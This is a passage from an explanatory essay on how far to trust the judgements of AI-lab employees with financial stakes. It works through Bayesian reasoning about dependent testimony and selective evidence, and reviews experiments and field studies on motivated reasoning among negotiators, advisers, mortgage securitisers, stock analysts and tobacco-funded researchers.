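The extra credibility also applies only to the part of a statement that hurts the speaker. In Williamson v. United States (1994), a man caught with cocaine in his car admitted carrying it but said it belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court reasoned in its opinion, published by FindLaw, that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves falsely, but that this does not make the rest of a confession more credible. Blaming somebody else can help the speaker get a lighter sentence. If Nell told her friend that the company had rushed a release but was still far safer than its rivals, the friend should give extra credence only to the claim that the release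 was rushed.

It can be hard to tell what is against someone's interest. A company that is selling shares has good legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so Anthropic's warning to investors that AI could be catastrophic may not be the admission it sounds like. An employee who resigns in protest gives up unvested shares but may gain admirers, or a job with an organisation that shares their view.

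The friend also has to consider how they heard about the dissent. If 5 per cent of a company's 5,300 people dissented, there would be about 265 critics even if the lab were net positive. Reading about one of them in a newspaper is therefore very different from asking Nell, whose answer the friend didn't know in advance. The existence of a dissenter such as Jacob Coxon is hardly evidence against the lab, and how much weight a dissenter's criticism deserves depends on what they saw inside the company.

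### A hundred colleagues who agree

Suppose the friend goes to a party at Nell's office and asks a hundred of her colleagues, who all say yes. If their answers were independent, the friend could multiply the ratios. The product, 1.1875 to the power of 100, is about 29 million, so the friend would leave with odds of 29 million to one that the company is good for the world.

If a hundred employees of a net-positive lab all say that it is net-positive, something they share besides the truth is probably influencing their answers. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of saying no, all hundred would say yes only about once in 170 times.

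Goldman works out how much a second opinion should add. After hearing Nell, the friend should multiply the odds by

P(colleague says yes | Nell says yes, claim true) / P(colleague says yes | Nell says yes, claim false)

If the colleague is just as likely to agree with Nell when she is wrong as when she is right, this ratio is 1 and the colleague's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if the colleague agrees with her only 40 per cent of the time in either case. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

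Now suppose that, instead of three-quarters of employees being sure to say yes, there is a three-quarters chance that the shares and the office culture make everyone say yes. Otherwise each person thinks independently and is right 80 per cent of the time. One "yes" still raises the friend's estimate to 54 per cent, but ten raise it to only 51 per cent, and a hundred leave it at almost exactly 50. If the staff had been thinking for themselves, some of the hundred would have said no, so the friend can conclude that they weren't. On these assumptions, eighty yeses and twenty noes would be much stronger evidence in the company's favour than a hundred yeses.

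Real workplaces fall somewhere in between. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that share evidence, sources that confer and sources with similar backgrounds. All three descriptions fit Nell's colleagues, who read the same internal reports, talk at lunch and often trained in the same places. The paper reviews experiments in which people tended to overlook the redundancy when sources shared evidence, like someone who hears the same weather forecast from two friends and counts it twice.

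Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth fewer independent ones, often far fewer. In the simplest case, where n equally good sources give numerical estimates and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are worth about two, and adding more would never bring the total above two. The formula is only a rough guide for Nell's colleagues, because they give yes-or-no answers rather than numerical estimates, but two independent answers from them would put the friend at 59 per cent.

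The friend won't know how correlated the sources are. de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, studied how to get the best worst-case guarantee in that position. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, such as taking or declining a job at the lab, this means using the single best source and ignoring the rest. This strategy is very cautious, and a listener who knows something about how the sources are related can do better. But it is a sensible corrective for anyone impressed that a hundred people with the same employer agree.

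Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies to Goldman that agreement can add evidence even when it isn't independent. For example, followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. If several careful engineers have watched Nell at work for years and now defer to her on safety, that is some reason to think she has good judgement. To rely on this, the friend would have to know that they chose her for her judgement and would have chosen someone else if it had been poor.

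No formula will give the right discount for the views of people in a real office. Pilditch and colleagues argue that the usual Bayesian tools, which work well for a few witnesses, cannot represent even a small network of people who keep influencing one another.

### Arguments can be checked

In 1784, Sir James Johnston said that he disregarded the arguments of lawyers before the House of Commons because they were paid to speak. Samuel Johnson disagreed. According to Boswell's *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, Johnson replied that one might disregard purchased testimony, but that a good argument was good whoever made it. He borrowed Francis Bacon's comparison of testimony to an arrow shot from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer, and of argument to one shot from a crossbow, which "has equal force though shot by a child".

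Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on Read the Sequences, gives a probabilistic version of this. An expert's belief is evidence because the truth tends to produce good arguments and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Someone who has the whole argument and can follow it learns little more from the expert's agreement. In symbols, P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument). By the same reasoning, Nell's shares also stop mattering once the friend has her whole argument and can assess it. If she argues that rival labs copied a safety practice from her company, the friend can look up who adopted it and when.

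Yudkowsky grants that an expert's authority always counts for something, since an expert is more likely to know about counterevidence and some steps in an argument take years of experience to judge. Goldman points out that a layperson often cannot assess an expert's premises at all. The friend might then watch Nell debate a critic and see whether either leaves the other's points unanswered. That is some evidence of who knows more, though a practised speaker can seem to win without knowing more.

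Many of the things Nell says will be factual reports, which fall between bare testimony and argument. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, handles these with a "lie factor". This is the chance that a witness reports something that didn't happen, divided by the chance that she reports it if it did. Suppose Nell says that her company held back a model after it failed a safety test, and that this would happen at 60 per cent of net-positive labs and 20 per cent of others. The fact itself would have a likelihood ratio of 3. If L is the lie factor, her report of it has a ratio of

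(0.6 + 0.4L) / (0.2 + 0.8L)

The ratio is about 2.3 with a lie factor of 0.1 and about 1.3 with a lie factor of 0.5. The factor is probably low for a story about a delayed release, because other people could expose a false one. Nobody could expose Nell in the same way for saying that the company is good for the world, so the friend will usually learn more by asking her what happened than by asking for her verdict.

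### Which arguments get made

A stake can still affect which true things Nell mentions. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Nell did something similar when she talked about the hospital scans but left out the rushed release.

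Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences). The coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Somebody tosses it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If the speaker picked those three tosses before seeing any results, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89 per cent. If the speaker was listing every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the chance is 6 per cent. The listener has to consider how the speaker chose what to say as well as what they said.

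A weak argument can count against its conclusion when the speaker had every reason to give a strong one. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects that a speaker is choosing the most persuasive evidence available. If that speaker offers only weak evidence, the listener infers that there was probably nothing better. Suppose Nell would have a strong argument with probability 0.6 if the company were net positive and 0.2 if it were not, and would always use it if she had it. If she offers only the hospital scans, the absence of a strong argument has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8, which by itself would lower her friend's confidence that the company is net positive from 50 per cent to 33. The inference is weaker for lab employees than for most advocates, because their best evidence may be confidential.

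Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. A critic who knows the case against the labs has already factored it into his view. When Nell gives him a good argument on the other side, he can't dismiss it by supposing that she is hiding objections he has already counted.

### Why Nell cannot use the same sum

The friend stops at 54 per cent because Nell's "yes" is all the friend has. Nell also has the test results and the internal arguments about releases. Suppose that together these have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would take someone from 50 per cent to 80. If Nell lowered her own estimate to 54 per cent because an employee's "yes" justifies no more than that, she would be ignoring everything she had read.

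She can't count her own belief as extra evidence either, because it came from evidence she has already counted. Multiplying her odds by 1.19 again would take her from 80 per cent to 83, and she could then multiply once more on the grounds that she still believed it.

A person's conclusion is evidence about the facts only if the person reached it from the evidence. In his essay *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky compares two people who write down which of two boxes contains a diamond. One examines the boxes, then writes a conclusion. The other takes money from the owner of one box, writes the conclusion the owner wants at the bottom of the page, and then fills in the arguments above it. The second person's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

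Nell can't be sure which of these she is more like. If a fair reader would have given her evidence a ratio of 1.5 and she has been treating it as 4, she should be 60 per cent confident rather than 80. She can't work out the size of that error from the 0.80 in her friend's sum, because that figure covers employees who lie, employees who never looked into the question and employees who looked hard and misjudged it. She needs to know how far a stake shifts the judgement of someone trying to be accurate, which an experiment can measure by giving people the same evidence and different stakes.

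## Do financial stakes change sincere judgement in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, people who stand to gain from one answer often come to believe it, even when the experimenter pays them to be accurate and nobody else will see their answers. The effect is clearest when the evidence is vague and the person has a side to represent as well as money to gain. When the evidence is clear and only money is at stake, careful experiments have found no bias.

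### How to separate belief from speech

If a researcher paid Nell a thousand dollars to say that her company is net positive, nobody would learn anything about what she thinks. An experiment on sincere belief has to give people a reason to want one answer to be true and a separate reason to report what they think. Researchers usually do this by giving everyone the same evidence, drawing lots to decide who gains from which answer, and paying a bonus for a private judgement that comes close to the truth. Someone who thinks a legal claim is worth $30,000 but writes down $50,000 out of loyalty to her side loses the bonus and gains nothing.

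Random assignment rules out a selection effect and lets researchers detect bias even when nobody knows the right answer. Spamann (2019) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that if two randomly chosen groups make different predictions from the same evidence, at least one group must be wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. If people without a stake tend to guess too low, a stake in a high answer could bring somebody closer to the truth.

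Some early experiments on wishful thinking measured people's bets rather than their beliefs. People bet more aggressively on outcomes they wanted, but did not seem to think those outcomes were any more likely. A football fan may bet £20 on her own team because winning that way would be fun, even though she knows they will probably lose.

Adding an accuracy bonus creates a different complication, because it gives people a reason to hedge. Suppose a participant gets $10 if a share price rises, plus $5 if she correctly predicts whether it will, and thinks the chances are even. If she predicts a rise, she gets $15 or nothing. If she predicts a fall, she gets $10 or $5. A cautious person would therefore predict a fall as insurance. Hedging shifts predictions in the opposite direction from wishful thinking, so people who still predict the outcome they hope for probably believe it.

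### A motorcycle accident in Texas

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They adapted a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000, and randomly assigned students to play the motorcyclist or the driver. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony. They knew that a Texas judge had read the same material and set an award, which turned out to be $30,560. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the award, and earned an extra dollar if the guess was within $5,000 of it.

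*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the other payments, which gave the students a stake in the result. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to them. They had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each student $5,000 in pretend legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's figure applied.

Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. In this group, the motorcyclists guessed about $18,500 higher than the drivers, on average. The other half read the file and made their guesses before they learned their roles. In that group, the motorcyclists' and drivers' average guesses differed by about $7,000, which could easily have been due to chance.

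People without a side predictably showed no clear bias, so the later results are more informative. By the time they negotiated, both groups knew their roles and had the same money at stake. But 28 per cent of the pairs who had known their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. When the students later rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, those who had known their roles from the start also showed more bias. A stake apparently had much less effect on people who had already formed a view of the evidence. Autor's slides suggest that this is because people can easily read a file in a biased way, but find it harder to move an estimate that they have already made fairly.

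Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with MBA students at two American universities. In the 26 pairs who negotiated in the ordinary way, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, about 70 per cent of the award itself. About a third of these pairs never settled. Across all 49 pairs, including some who had first listed the weaknesses in their own case, the private guesses of those who failed to settle had been $41,800 apart, compared with $6,562 for those who settled. People who guessed in their own favour therefore acted on their guesses, at some cost to themselves, which is further evidence that the guesses were sincere.

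The 1995 estimate of the effect may be too large, though. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers, which gave them more control over what the participants saw and heard. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. In a Bayesian analysis comparing the original finding with no effect, the new data mostly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, because the results pointed the same way and the participants' biased weighing of the legal arguments fully explained the drop in settlements.

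### Is it the money or the side?

A student who plays the motorcyclist may be biased both because she earns more if the award is high and because she has been thinking of herself as the injured party. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to separate these two causes in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

In one of their experiments, 112 people worked in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a company called E-Settle, and an adviser for each of them. The advisers first gave their clients advice that both the buyer and the seller could see. Then each adviser valued the company in a private report for the experimenter, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had put the value at $14 million, and advisers earned $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of that.

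The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups had read the same information, and exaggerating in the private report could only cost them money.

The researchers also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client to reward them with future business. The bias did not differ significantly between these groups. Even advisers on the flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client, gave biased private valuations.

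This is awkward for Sinclair, because the advisers believed what suited their clients whether or not their own pay depended on it. But the experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Moore and colleagues also suggest that money gives people an obvious explanation for having taken a side. An adviser who thinks "I said that because they paid me" has less need to believe what she said. If so, a volunteer who defends Nell's company might end up more convinced than someone paid to defend it.

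The advisers knew that their roles had affected them, but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In an experiment with another 112 people, all the advisers received a flat fee, and the sellers' advisers still gave private valuations about $5 million higher than the buyers' advisers did. The advisers could also bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation. Of all the advisers, 57 per cent took the bet, but only 25 per cent were that close.

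Spamann found a similar effect with no money involved. Over six semesters, 391 law students were randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Most had known which side they were on for 40 minutes or less. Afterwards, over half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those who had argued against it. Spamann did not pay for accuracy, but the survey was anonymous and the students had nothing to gain from either prediction.

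Taking a side is therefore enough to bias people, so the accident case is weak evidence about money in particular, because the students in it both took a side and were paid.

### Advisers who learn about a commission

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of money better by varying when people learned about it. Participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on their choice. RIA Intel's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors* reports that more than 2,000 people took part through an online work platform. Some learned about the commission before looking at the investments, and others only after privately evaluating them.

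The advisers who learned about the commission early were more likely to give biased advice. Both groups had the same reason to lie when they made their recommendations, so lying alone can't explain the difference. Learning about the commission first also changed what advisers believed about the investments and which ones they preferred, so they seem to have persuaded themselves before they advised the client.

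The bias survived when advisers had only a slim justification for the investment that paid them, but it disappeared when the researchers removed every justification. An adviser might convince herself that a riskier investment is worth it for the higher return, but she can hardly do so if the investment is worse in every respect.

Nell is more like these advisers than like the students in the accident case. A student playing the motorcyclist earns more if the judge's award is high, so she has a reason to hope that it is. An adviser gets the commission whether or not the investment is good, and the value of Nell's shares likewise doesn't depend on whether her company is good for the world. The adviser and Nell instead gain a clear conscience from believing that the investment or the company is good.

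### Price charts and electric shocks

Participants in Mayraz (2011), *Wishful Thinking*, saw a chart of a financial asset's past price and earned a bonus for accurately predicting its later price. They had no client and no side to argue. They also received an award that did not depend on their prediction. Some received a larger award if the price turned out high, and others if it turned out low.

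Participants who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher prices than those who gained from low ones, although the insurance motive should have pushed them the other way. This is the most direct evidence that money alone can affect a sincere forecast. The bias was smaller for charts that left people less uncertain, but paying more for accuracy did not reduce it.

In other experiments, participants had to identify patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They were significantly less accurate when the correct answer was bad news for them. The bias was greater when the patterns were more ambiguous, and paying more for accuracy reduced it only when more effort could make the pattern clearer. The bias disappeared when a pattern meant that they might gain money.

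That last result suggests that fear influences belief more than greed does. If so, Nell might be biased more by the fear of losing her fortune than by the hope of enjoying it, and more still by the thought that she is helping to cause a catastrophe. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because Mayraz's participants were biased about how large an award they would get even though they had no shock or loss to fear.

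### Experiments that found no effect of money

If a stake biases people, they might revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. Barron tested this for purely financial news in *Belief updating* (2021). Participants judged which of two states was true as evidence came in. One state paid them more than the other, and neither reflected on their intelligence or character. On average, they revised their beliefs roughly in line with Bayes' rule and did not favour good news. Individuals differed a lot, but Barron found no evidence of a sizeable subgroup who treated good and bad news differently.

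Coutts (2019) used more money and a wider range of questions, which covered rolls of virtual dice, past temperatures, and how well participants had done on a quiz compared with other people. Coutts randomly attached prizes of $80 to some outcomes and paid participants for reporting accurate beliefs. Participants did not give good news too much weight and, if anything, gave more weight to bad news. Overall, they revised their beliefs slightly too little.

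People updated just as unevenly when the news was neither good nor bad for them, so the stakes can't have been the cause. If Coutts had asked only about outcomes with prizes attached, the uneven updating might have seemed to come from people's hopes and fears. If Nell is slow to change her mind about her company, a critic could make the same mistake by blaming her shares without checking whether she is just as slow to change her mind about other things, such as nuclear power.

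People respond more to good news in some similar experiments, more to bad news in others, and equally to both in still others.

These results can probably be reconciled with the accident case. In the experiments by Barron and Coutts, participants knew how reliable each piece of evidence was. If a ball is drawn from one of two urns and you know what each contains, you can calculate how much the draw should change your mind, which leaves little room for argument. The accident file contained witness testimony, maps and police reports, and there was no formula for combining them. A student who wanted the driver to be at fault could reasonably decide that the driver's witness had a poor view of the road.

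This explanation also fits what Mayraz found with the less uncertain charts and what Gneezy and colleagues found when they removed every justification. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The accident case, unlike Barron's experiment, asked people to play a part. An experiment would have to vary the role and the clarity of the evidence separately to show how much each contributes.

### How motivated reasoning works

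The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a conclusion can believe it only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable to them. She thought their wishes affect which memories and arguments they use to build that case. This would explain why a stake has little influence when the evidence is clear.

A person's wishes could affect what they look up, how hard they check it and what they remember. Everyone in the accident experiments received the same file and could not look for anything else, so these experiments show the effects on checking and memory. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe a 1993 experiment in which each side remembered more of the arguments in its own favour and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997),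 reviewing their own work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

Checking one side's arguments more than the other's can mislead a person even if she judges every objection correctly. Suppose Nell reads ten articles by critics of her company and ten by its defenders. Half the articles on each side contain a serious error that she would find if she checked. She checks all ten of the critics' articles and rejects five, but she checks only two of the defenders' articles and rejects one. She now has nine articles in the company's favour and five against it, even though she had a good reason for every rejection.

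If each remaining article is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in its own direction, the four extra articles raise her confidence that the company is net positive from 50 per cent to about 67. If she had checked every article, she would have had five on each side and stayed at 50. Reviewing her reasons for rejecting the six articles wouldn't reveal the problem, because those reasons were all sound and the problem is with the eight she never checked.

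An experiment that gives everyone the same file leaves out one-sided searching for evidence, so it may understate the bias of people who do their own research.

This also helps to explain why paying people for accuracy does so little to reduce bias. Stark and Milyavsky report that Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner offered students €100 for correctly predicting the verdict in a simulated criminal case in which they had acted for the prosecution or the defence. The money did not reduce their bias. A student who wants the €100 will think harder about the case, but may well use the extra time to think of more arguments for her own side.

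Spamann doubts that the bias comes from wanting a particular conclusion, and prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias continues after people have left the role and no longer have a reason to favour their side. On this view, people tend to make evidence fit together. A student looks for the government's best arguments because that is her job, the facts and precedents start to form a coherent story, and the story still seems right to her when the job is over.

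The two explanations are hard to separate, because giving people a role can also change what they want. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or the accused student. Although the researchers told them to be fair and objective, the participants reached biased judgements and came to hope that their side would win.

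Nell might see the company more clearly after selling her shares and leaving if her bias comes from wanting to be right about it. But if the bias comes from three years of fitting evidence into a story, she would probably still believe the story after she left. In that case, an employee whose job is to explain the company's safety policy to outsiders could be more biased than a much richer colleague who maintains the payroll software.

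Some people are more prone to this bias than others. Stark and Milyavsky gave an injury case to 468 law students at twelve American law schools and measured how strongly each preferred definite answers to ambiguity. Students with a stronger preference for definite answers were more biased towards their own side, both in predicting the judge's decision and in judging what settlement would be fair. We may therefore need to discount the views of two engineers with identical shares by quite different amounts.

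Whether a company is net positive is a very ambiguous question. It involves uncertain facts and also value judgements, such as how to weigh better medical scans now against a small added risk of catastrophe later. Self-interest affects value judgements too. *Creating Convergence* cites a 1979 study by David Messick and Keith Sentis about fair pay for two people, one of whom had worked seven hours for $25 and the other ten hours. Participants thought $35.24 was fair for the ten hours when they imagined having worked them themselves, but $30.29 when the other person had. The researchers could not pay anyone for accuracy because a question about fairness has no answer key, and the same is true of the value judgements in Nell's question.

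### From an hour in the laboratory to years at a company

Participants in these experiments usually had a few dollars at stake for about an hour. A typical Anthropic employee had about $10 million in shares when the company went public, and many had spent years there. The experiments don't show that the bias grows with the money, though no experiment has offered anyone $10 million. Changing how advisers were rewarded made no clear difference to their private valuations, and Coutts's $80 prizes had no detectable effect on how people responded to news.

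There are several reasons to expect a larger effect at a company. Nobody pays Nell to be accurate about whether her employer is net positive, so she lacks even the small incentive for accuracy that the laboratory provided. She also chooses what she reads, and she learned about her shares before she saw most of the evidence, like the advisers who found out about the commission first.

The pressure on Nell is also gradual. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes moral seduction theory to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Each step can be small enough to seem reasonable. An engineer who accepts a slightly shorter safety test in March may use it as the standard in June, and so accept a test she would have objected to when she joined.

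Experience may not protect people either. Babcock, Farber and colleagues gave trial lawyers and students a product liability case and found over-optimism only among people with experience in the role they were playing (*Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes*). Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors five deliberately unclear accounting problems. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Years of experience made no difference. The researchers did not pay the auditors for accuracy, so some may have given the answer they would give a client rather than the one they believed.

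Colleagues can make things worse. In experimental markets, some traders bet heavily on outcomes they wanted, and others became too optimistic because they took those bets as a sign of good information. Nell might similarly take her colleagues' decision to keep their shares as a sign of confidence, when some of them are only hoping for the best.

But there are also reasons to expect less bias than the experiments suggest. Students in the accident case had half an hour, a single file and an opponent who wanted their money. Nell has had three years to think, and she can talk to critics who have nothing to gain from her mistakes. If she is wrong about something she can check, such as how often a safety test fails, she may eventually find out.

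The bias may also level off quickly. In one of Spamann's semesters, students knew their side five days before the argument, and the gap between the two sides was 29 percentage points. The gap was 31 points in the classes where students learned their side just beforehand and answered the survey without a reminder to be neutral. This comparison is only suggestive, because Spamann did not assign students to these semesters at random and the teaching materials differed. But if 40 minutes can produce as much bias as five days, three years may not produce much more.

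As a rough guide, suppose that Nell's stake affects her about as much as a side affected those law students. Over all six semesters the gap was 30 points, which is what would happen if 30 per cent of students backed their own side whatever the evidence and the rest were unaffected by their side. In the earlier model, a careful person with Nell's information would be right 70 per cent of the time. If there was a 30 per cent chance that her stake had determined her answer, Nell should be about 61 per cent confident that her company is net positive, rather than 70. If years of wealth and habit had raised that chance to 60 per cent, she should be about 55 per cent confident.

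## Do paid professionals show the same bias at work?

The students in the accident case had a few dollars at stake for an hour. The people who packaged and sold mortgages on Wall Street before the 2008 crash had bonuses and careers at stake for years, and part of their job was to understand the housing market. Many were badly wrong about it, and the best evidence suggests that they believed in what they were selling. In other professions, experts have said things they did not believe, or companies have picked the experts and results that suited them.

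### Did Wall Street believe in the housing market?

House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent. Banks had helped to drive the boom by securitising mortgages, which means bundling thousands of them together and selling investors a share of the payments. After the crash, many people assumed that insiders had seen it coming and kept selling. The official inquiry's report described alarm bells "clanging inside financial institutions", and staff had called their own products garbage in emails that came out in lawsuits. But in August 2007 Joseph Cassano, of the insurer AIG's financial products arm, told investors he could not see a realistic scenario in which its mortgage deals lost a dollar. He may have been lying, or he may have believed it.

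In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied what people in the mortgage securities business did with their own homes to find out what they believed about the housing market. A manager's bonus may depend on selling mortgage securities, but nobody pays him to buy a holiday flat. If he expects prices to collapse, he can protect his own money by not buying, and he needn't tell anyone at work why. Cheng and colleagues considered purchases of an employer's shares less revealing, because people also buy those out of loyalty.

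They drew 400 mid-level securitisation managers from the registration list for the industry's biggest conference in January 2006, and traced their property deals through public records. They also traced the deals of 400 equity analysts, who worked for similar financial firms but covered companies outside housebuilding, and 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not practise property law. Neither of these groups had special knowledge of housing. Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least bought fewer than the other groups.

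| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes bought and moves to a more expensive home, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Effect of buying and selling on returns, 2000–2010, compared with keeping the original homes | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The first two rows are sums of the annual rates. The managers bought more and sold less than either the equity analysts or the lawyers, and their trading cost them more. After adjusting for age, their trading did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts', a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference from the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the managers were no more cautious than people who knew much less about mortgages.

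The managers' purchases and sales suggest that they didn't expect a crash, though a manager might have expected one and bought a house anyway because a large bonus let him move somewhere nicer. The managers' average income at the time of purchase did rise by 37 per cent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 per cent for the equity analysts. But somebody who knew the bonuses were about to stop would have bought a cheaper home relative to his income, and the managers' homes went from 3.2 times their income to 3.4. They also sold many of these homes in 2007 and 2008. Managers who had lost their jobs accounted for much of the difference from the analysts in those sales, which looks more like being caught out by the crash than planning for it.

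The managers did not seem to be leaving the risk to their lenders either. They borrowed about 80 per cent of the price, as the other groups did, and they did not favour states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. Cheng and colleagues could not see all the managers' investments, so the managers could have bet against housing in some other way, but such bets were difficult and expensive to make.

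These purchases are good evidence that most of the managers were not lying about the housing market as a whole. They are weaker evidence of what the managers believed about particular loans. The managers were not subprime borrowers themselves, so they could have known that many loans to poorer households were bad and still expected house prices in general to hold up. That would explain both the emails about garbage and the holiday flats. In the same way, Nell could know that her company had rushed a release and still sincerely believe that it does more good than harm.

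### Bias or an honest mistake?

People can be sincerely wrong without being biased, and Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who rationally weighed all the available information might still have missed the bubble. Two comparisons suggest that bias contributed to the mistake.

Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that issued mortgage securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. Both groups worked in the same market. The issuers made money when buyers were optimistic, while the investors lost money if they were too optimistic. The issuers' trading in their own homes did 6 percentage points worse than the investors'. An early draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong's *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2012), also looked at property lawyers, who understood the market but did not sell mortgage securities. The lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers.

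Both results are what we would expect if the stake had affected the managers' judgement. Neither proves that it did, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take a job selling mortgages. Well-informed managers should also have been more cautious in southern California, where the boom and bust were much larger than in New York. Instead, they bought even more aggressively there compared with equity analysts, although that comparison covers only 52 people.

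This still adds something useful to the experiments. A student with half an hour and a file of testimony might be careless, but these were experienced people making some of the largest purchases of their lives. They made errors even though having their own money at stake gave them a strong reason to be accurate.

### Analysts who speak in two tongues

Stock analysts publish both recommendations to buy, hold or sell a company's shares and forecasts of its earnings. In 2014 the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar compared the two to separate deliberate distortion from honest over-optimism. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both, while one trying to get small investors to buy has a reason to exaggerate only the recommendation. Small investors tend to follow recommendations, whereas forecasts matter more to professional investors.

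Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that many analysts issued a relatively high recommendation and a relatively low forecast for the same company on the same day. They called this "speaking in two tongues", and it was more common among analysts whose incentives conflicted more with investors' interests. So a good deal of the optimism in recommendations did not reflect what analysts believed.

The lower forecast may not be the honest one, since a company's executives like forecasts they can beat. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Li and Xing, 2019) found that analysts who used the strategy made somewhat less accurate forecasts for the companies concerned. But they were more likely to stay at their firm or avoid demotion the following year, which suggests that their employers valued something else more than accuracy.

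The contrast with the housing study makes it hard to generalise about whether people in finance are sincere, but it suggests that we can test sincerity by comparing what the same person says or does in front of different audiences. If Nell told a journalist that the next model would be safe, and on the same day bet a colleague at even odds that it would fail its safety tests, her friend should suspect that she was lying to the journalist. If she took the same view everywhere, lying would be less likely, but motivated reasoning and selection would still be possible.

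### Research that companies pay for

Tobacco research has produced some of the largest differences between the conclusions of people with a stake and people without one. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that 94 per cent of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the other reviews. After Barnes and Bero took account of each article's quality, peer review, topic and year, industry ties were the only factor that predicted this conclusion, and they raised the odds of it about 88 times.

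Because passive smoking is harmful, these figures measure how often people with a stake say "yes" when the answer is no, which Nell's friend could not look up at dinner. Suppose that every reviewer would have called passive smoking harmless if it had been. A verdict of "harmless" from an author with industry ties would then have had a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.94, which raises a reader's confidence that it is harmless from 50 per cent to about 52. The same verdict from an author without ties would have had a ratio of 1 / 0.13, which raises it to 88 per cent. Readers in 1995 would have been right to ignore the industry's reviewers almost completely.

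But motivated reasoning probably explains only part of the 94 per cent. According to a European Environment Agency report, the industry's strategies included paying for research that supported its position and suppressing research that did not. A company that finds sceptical scientists and funds them will get sceptical reviews without changing anybody's mind. The industry also sometimes changed what an author wrote. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how Philip Morris executives commissioned consultants to write articles for medical journals. One consultant had concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death, but the executives persuaded him to write instead that its role was "less well established". By 2004, other medical publications had cited his review at least 19 times.

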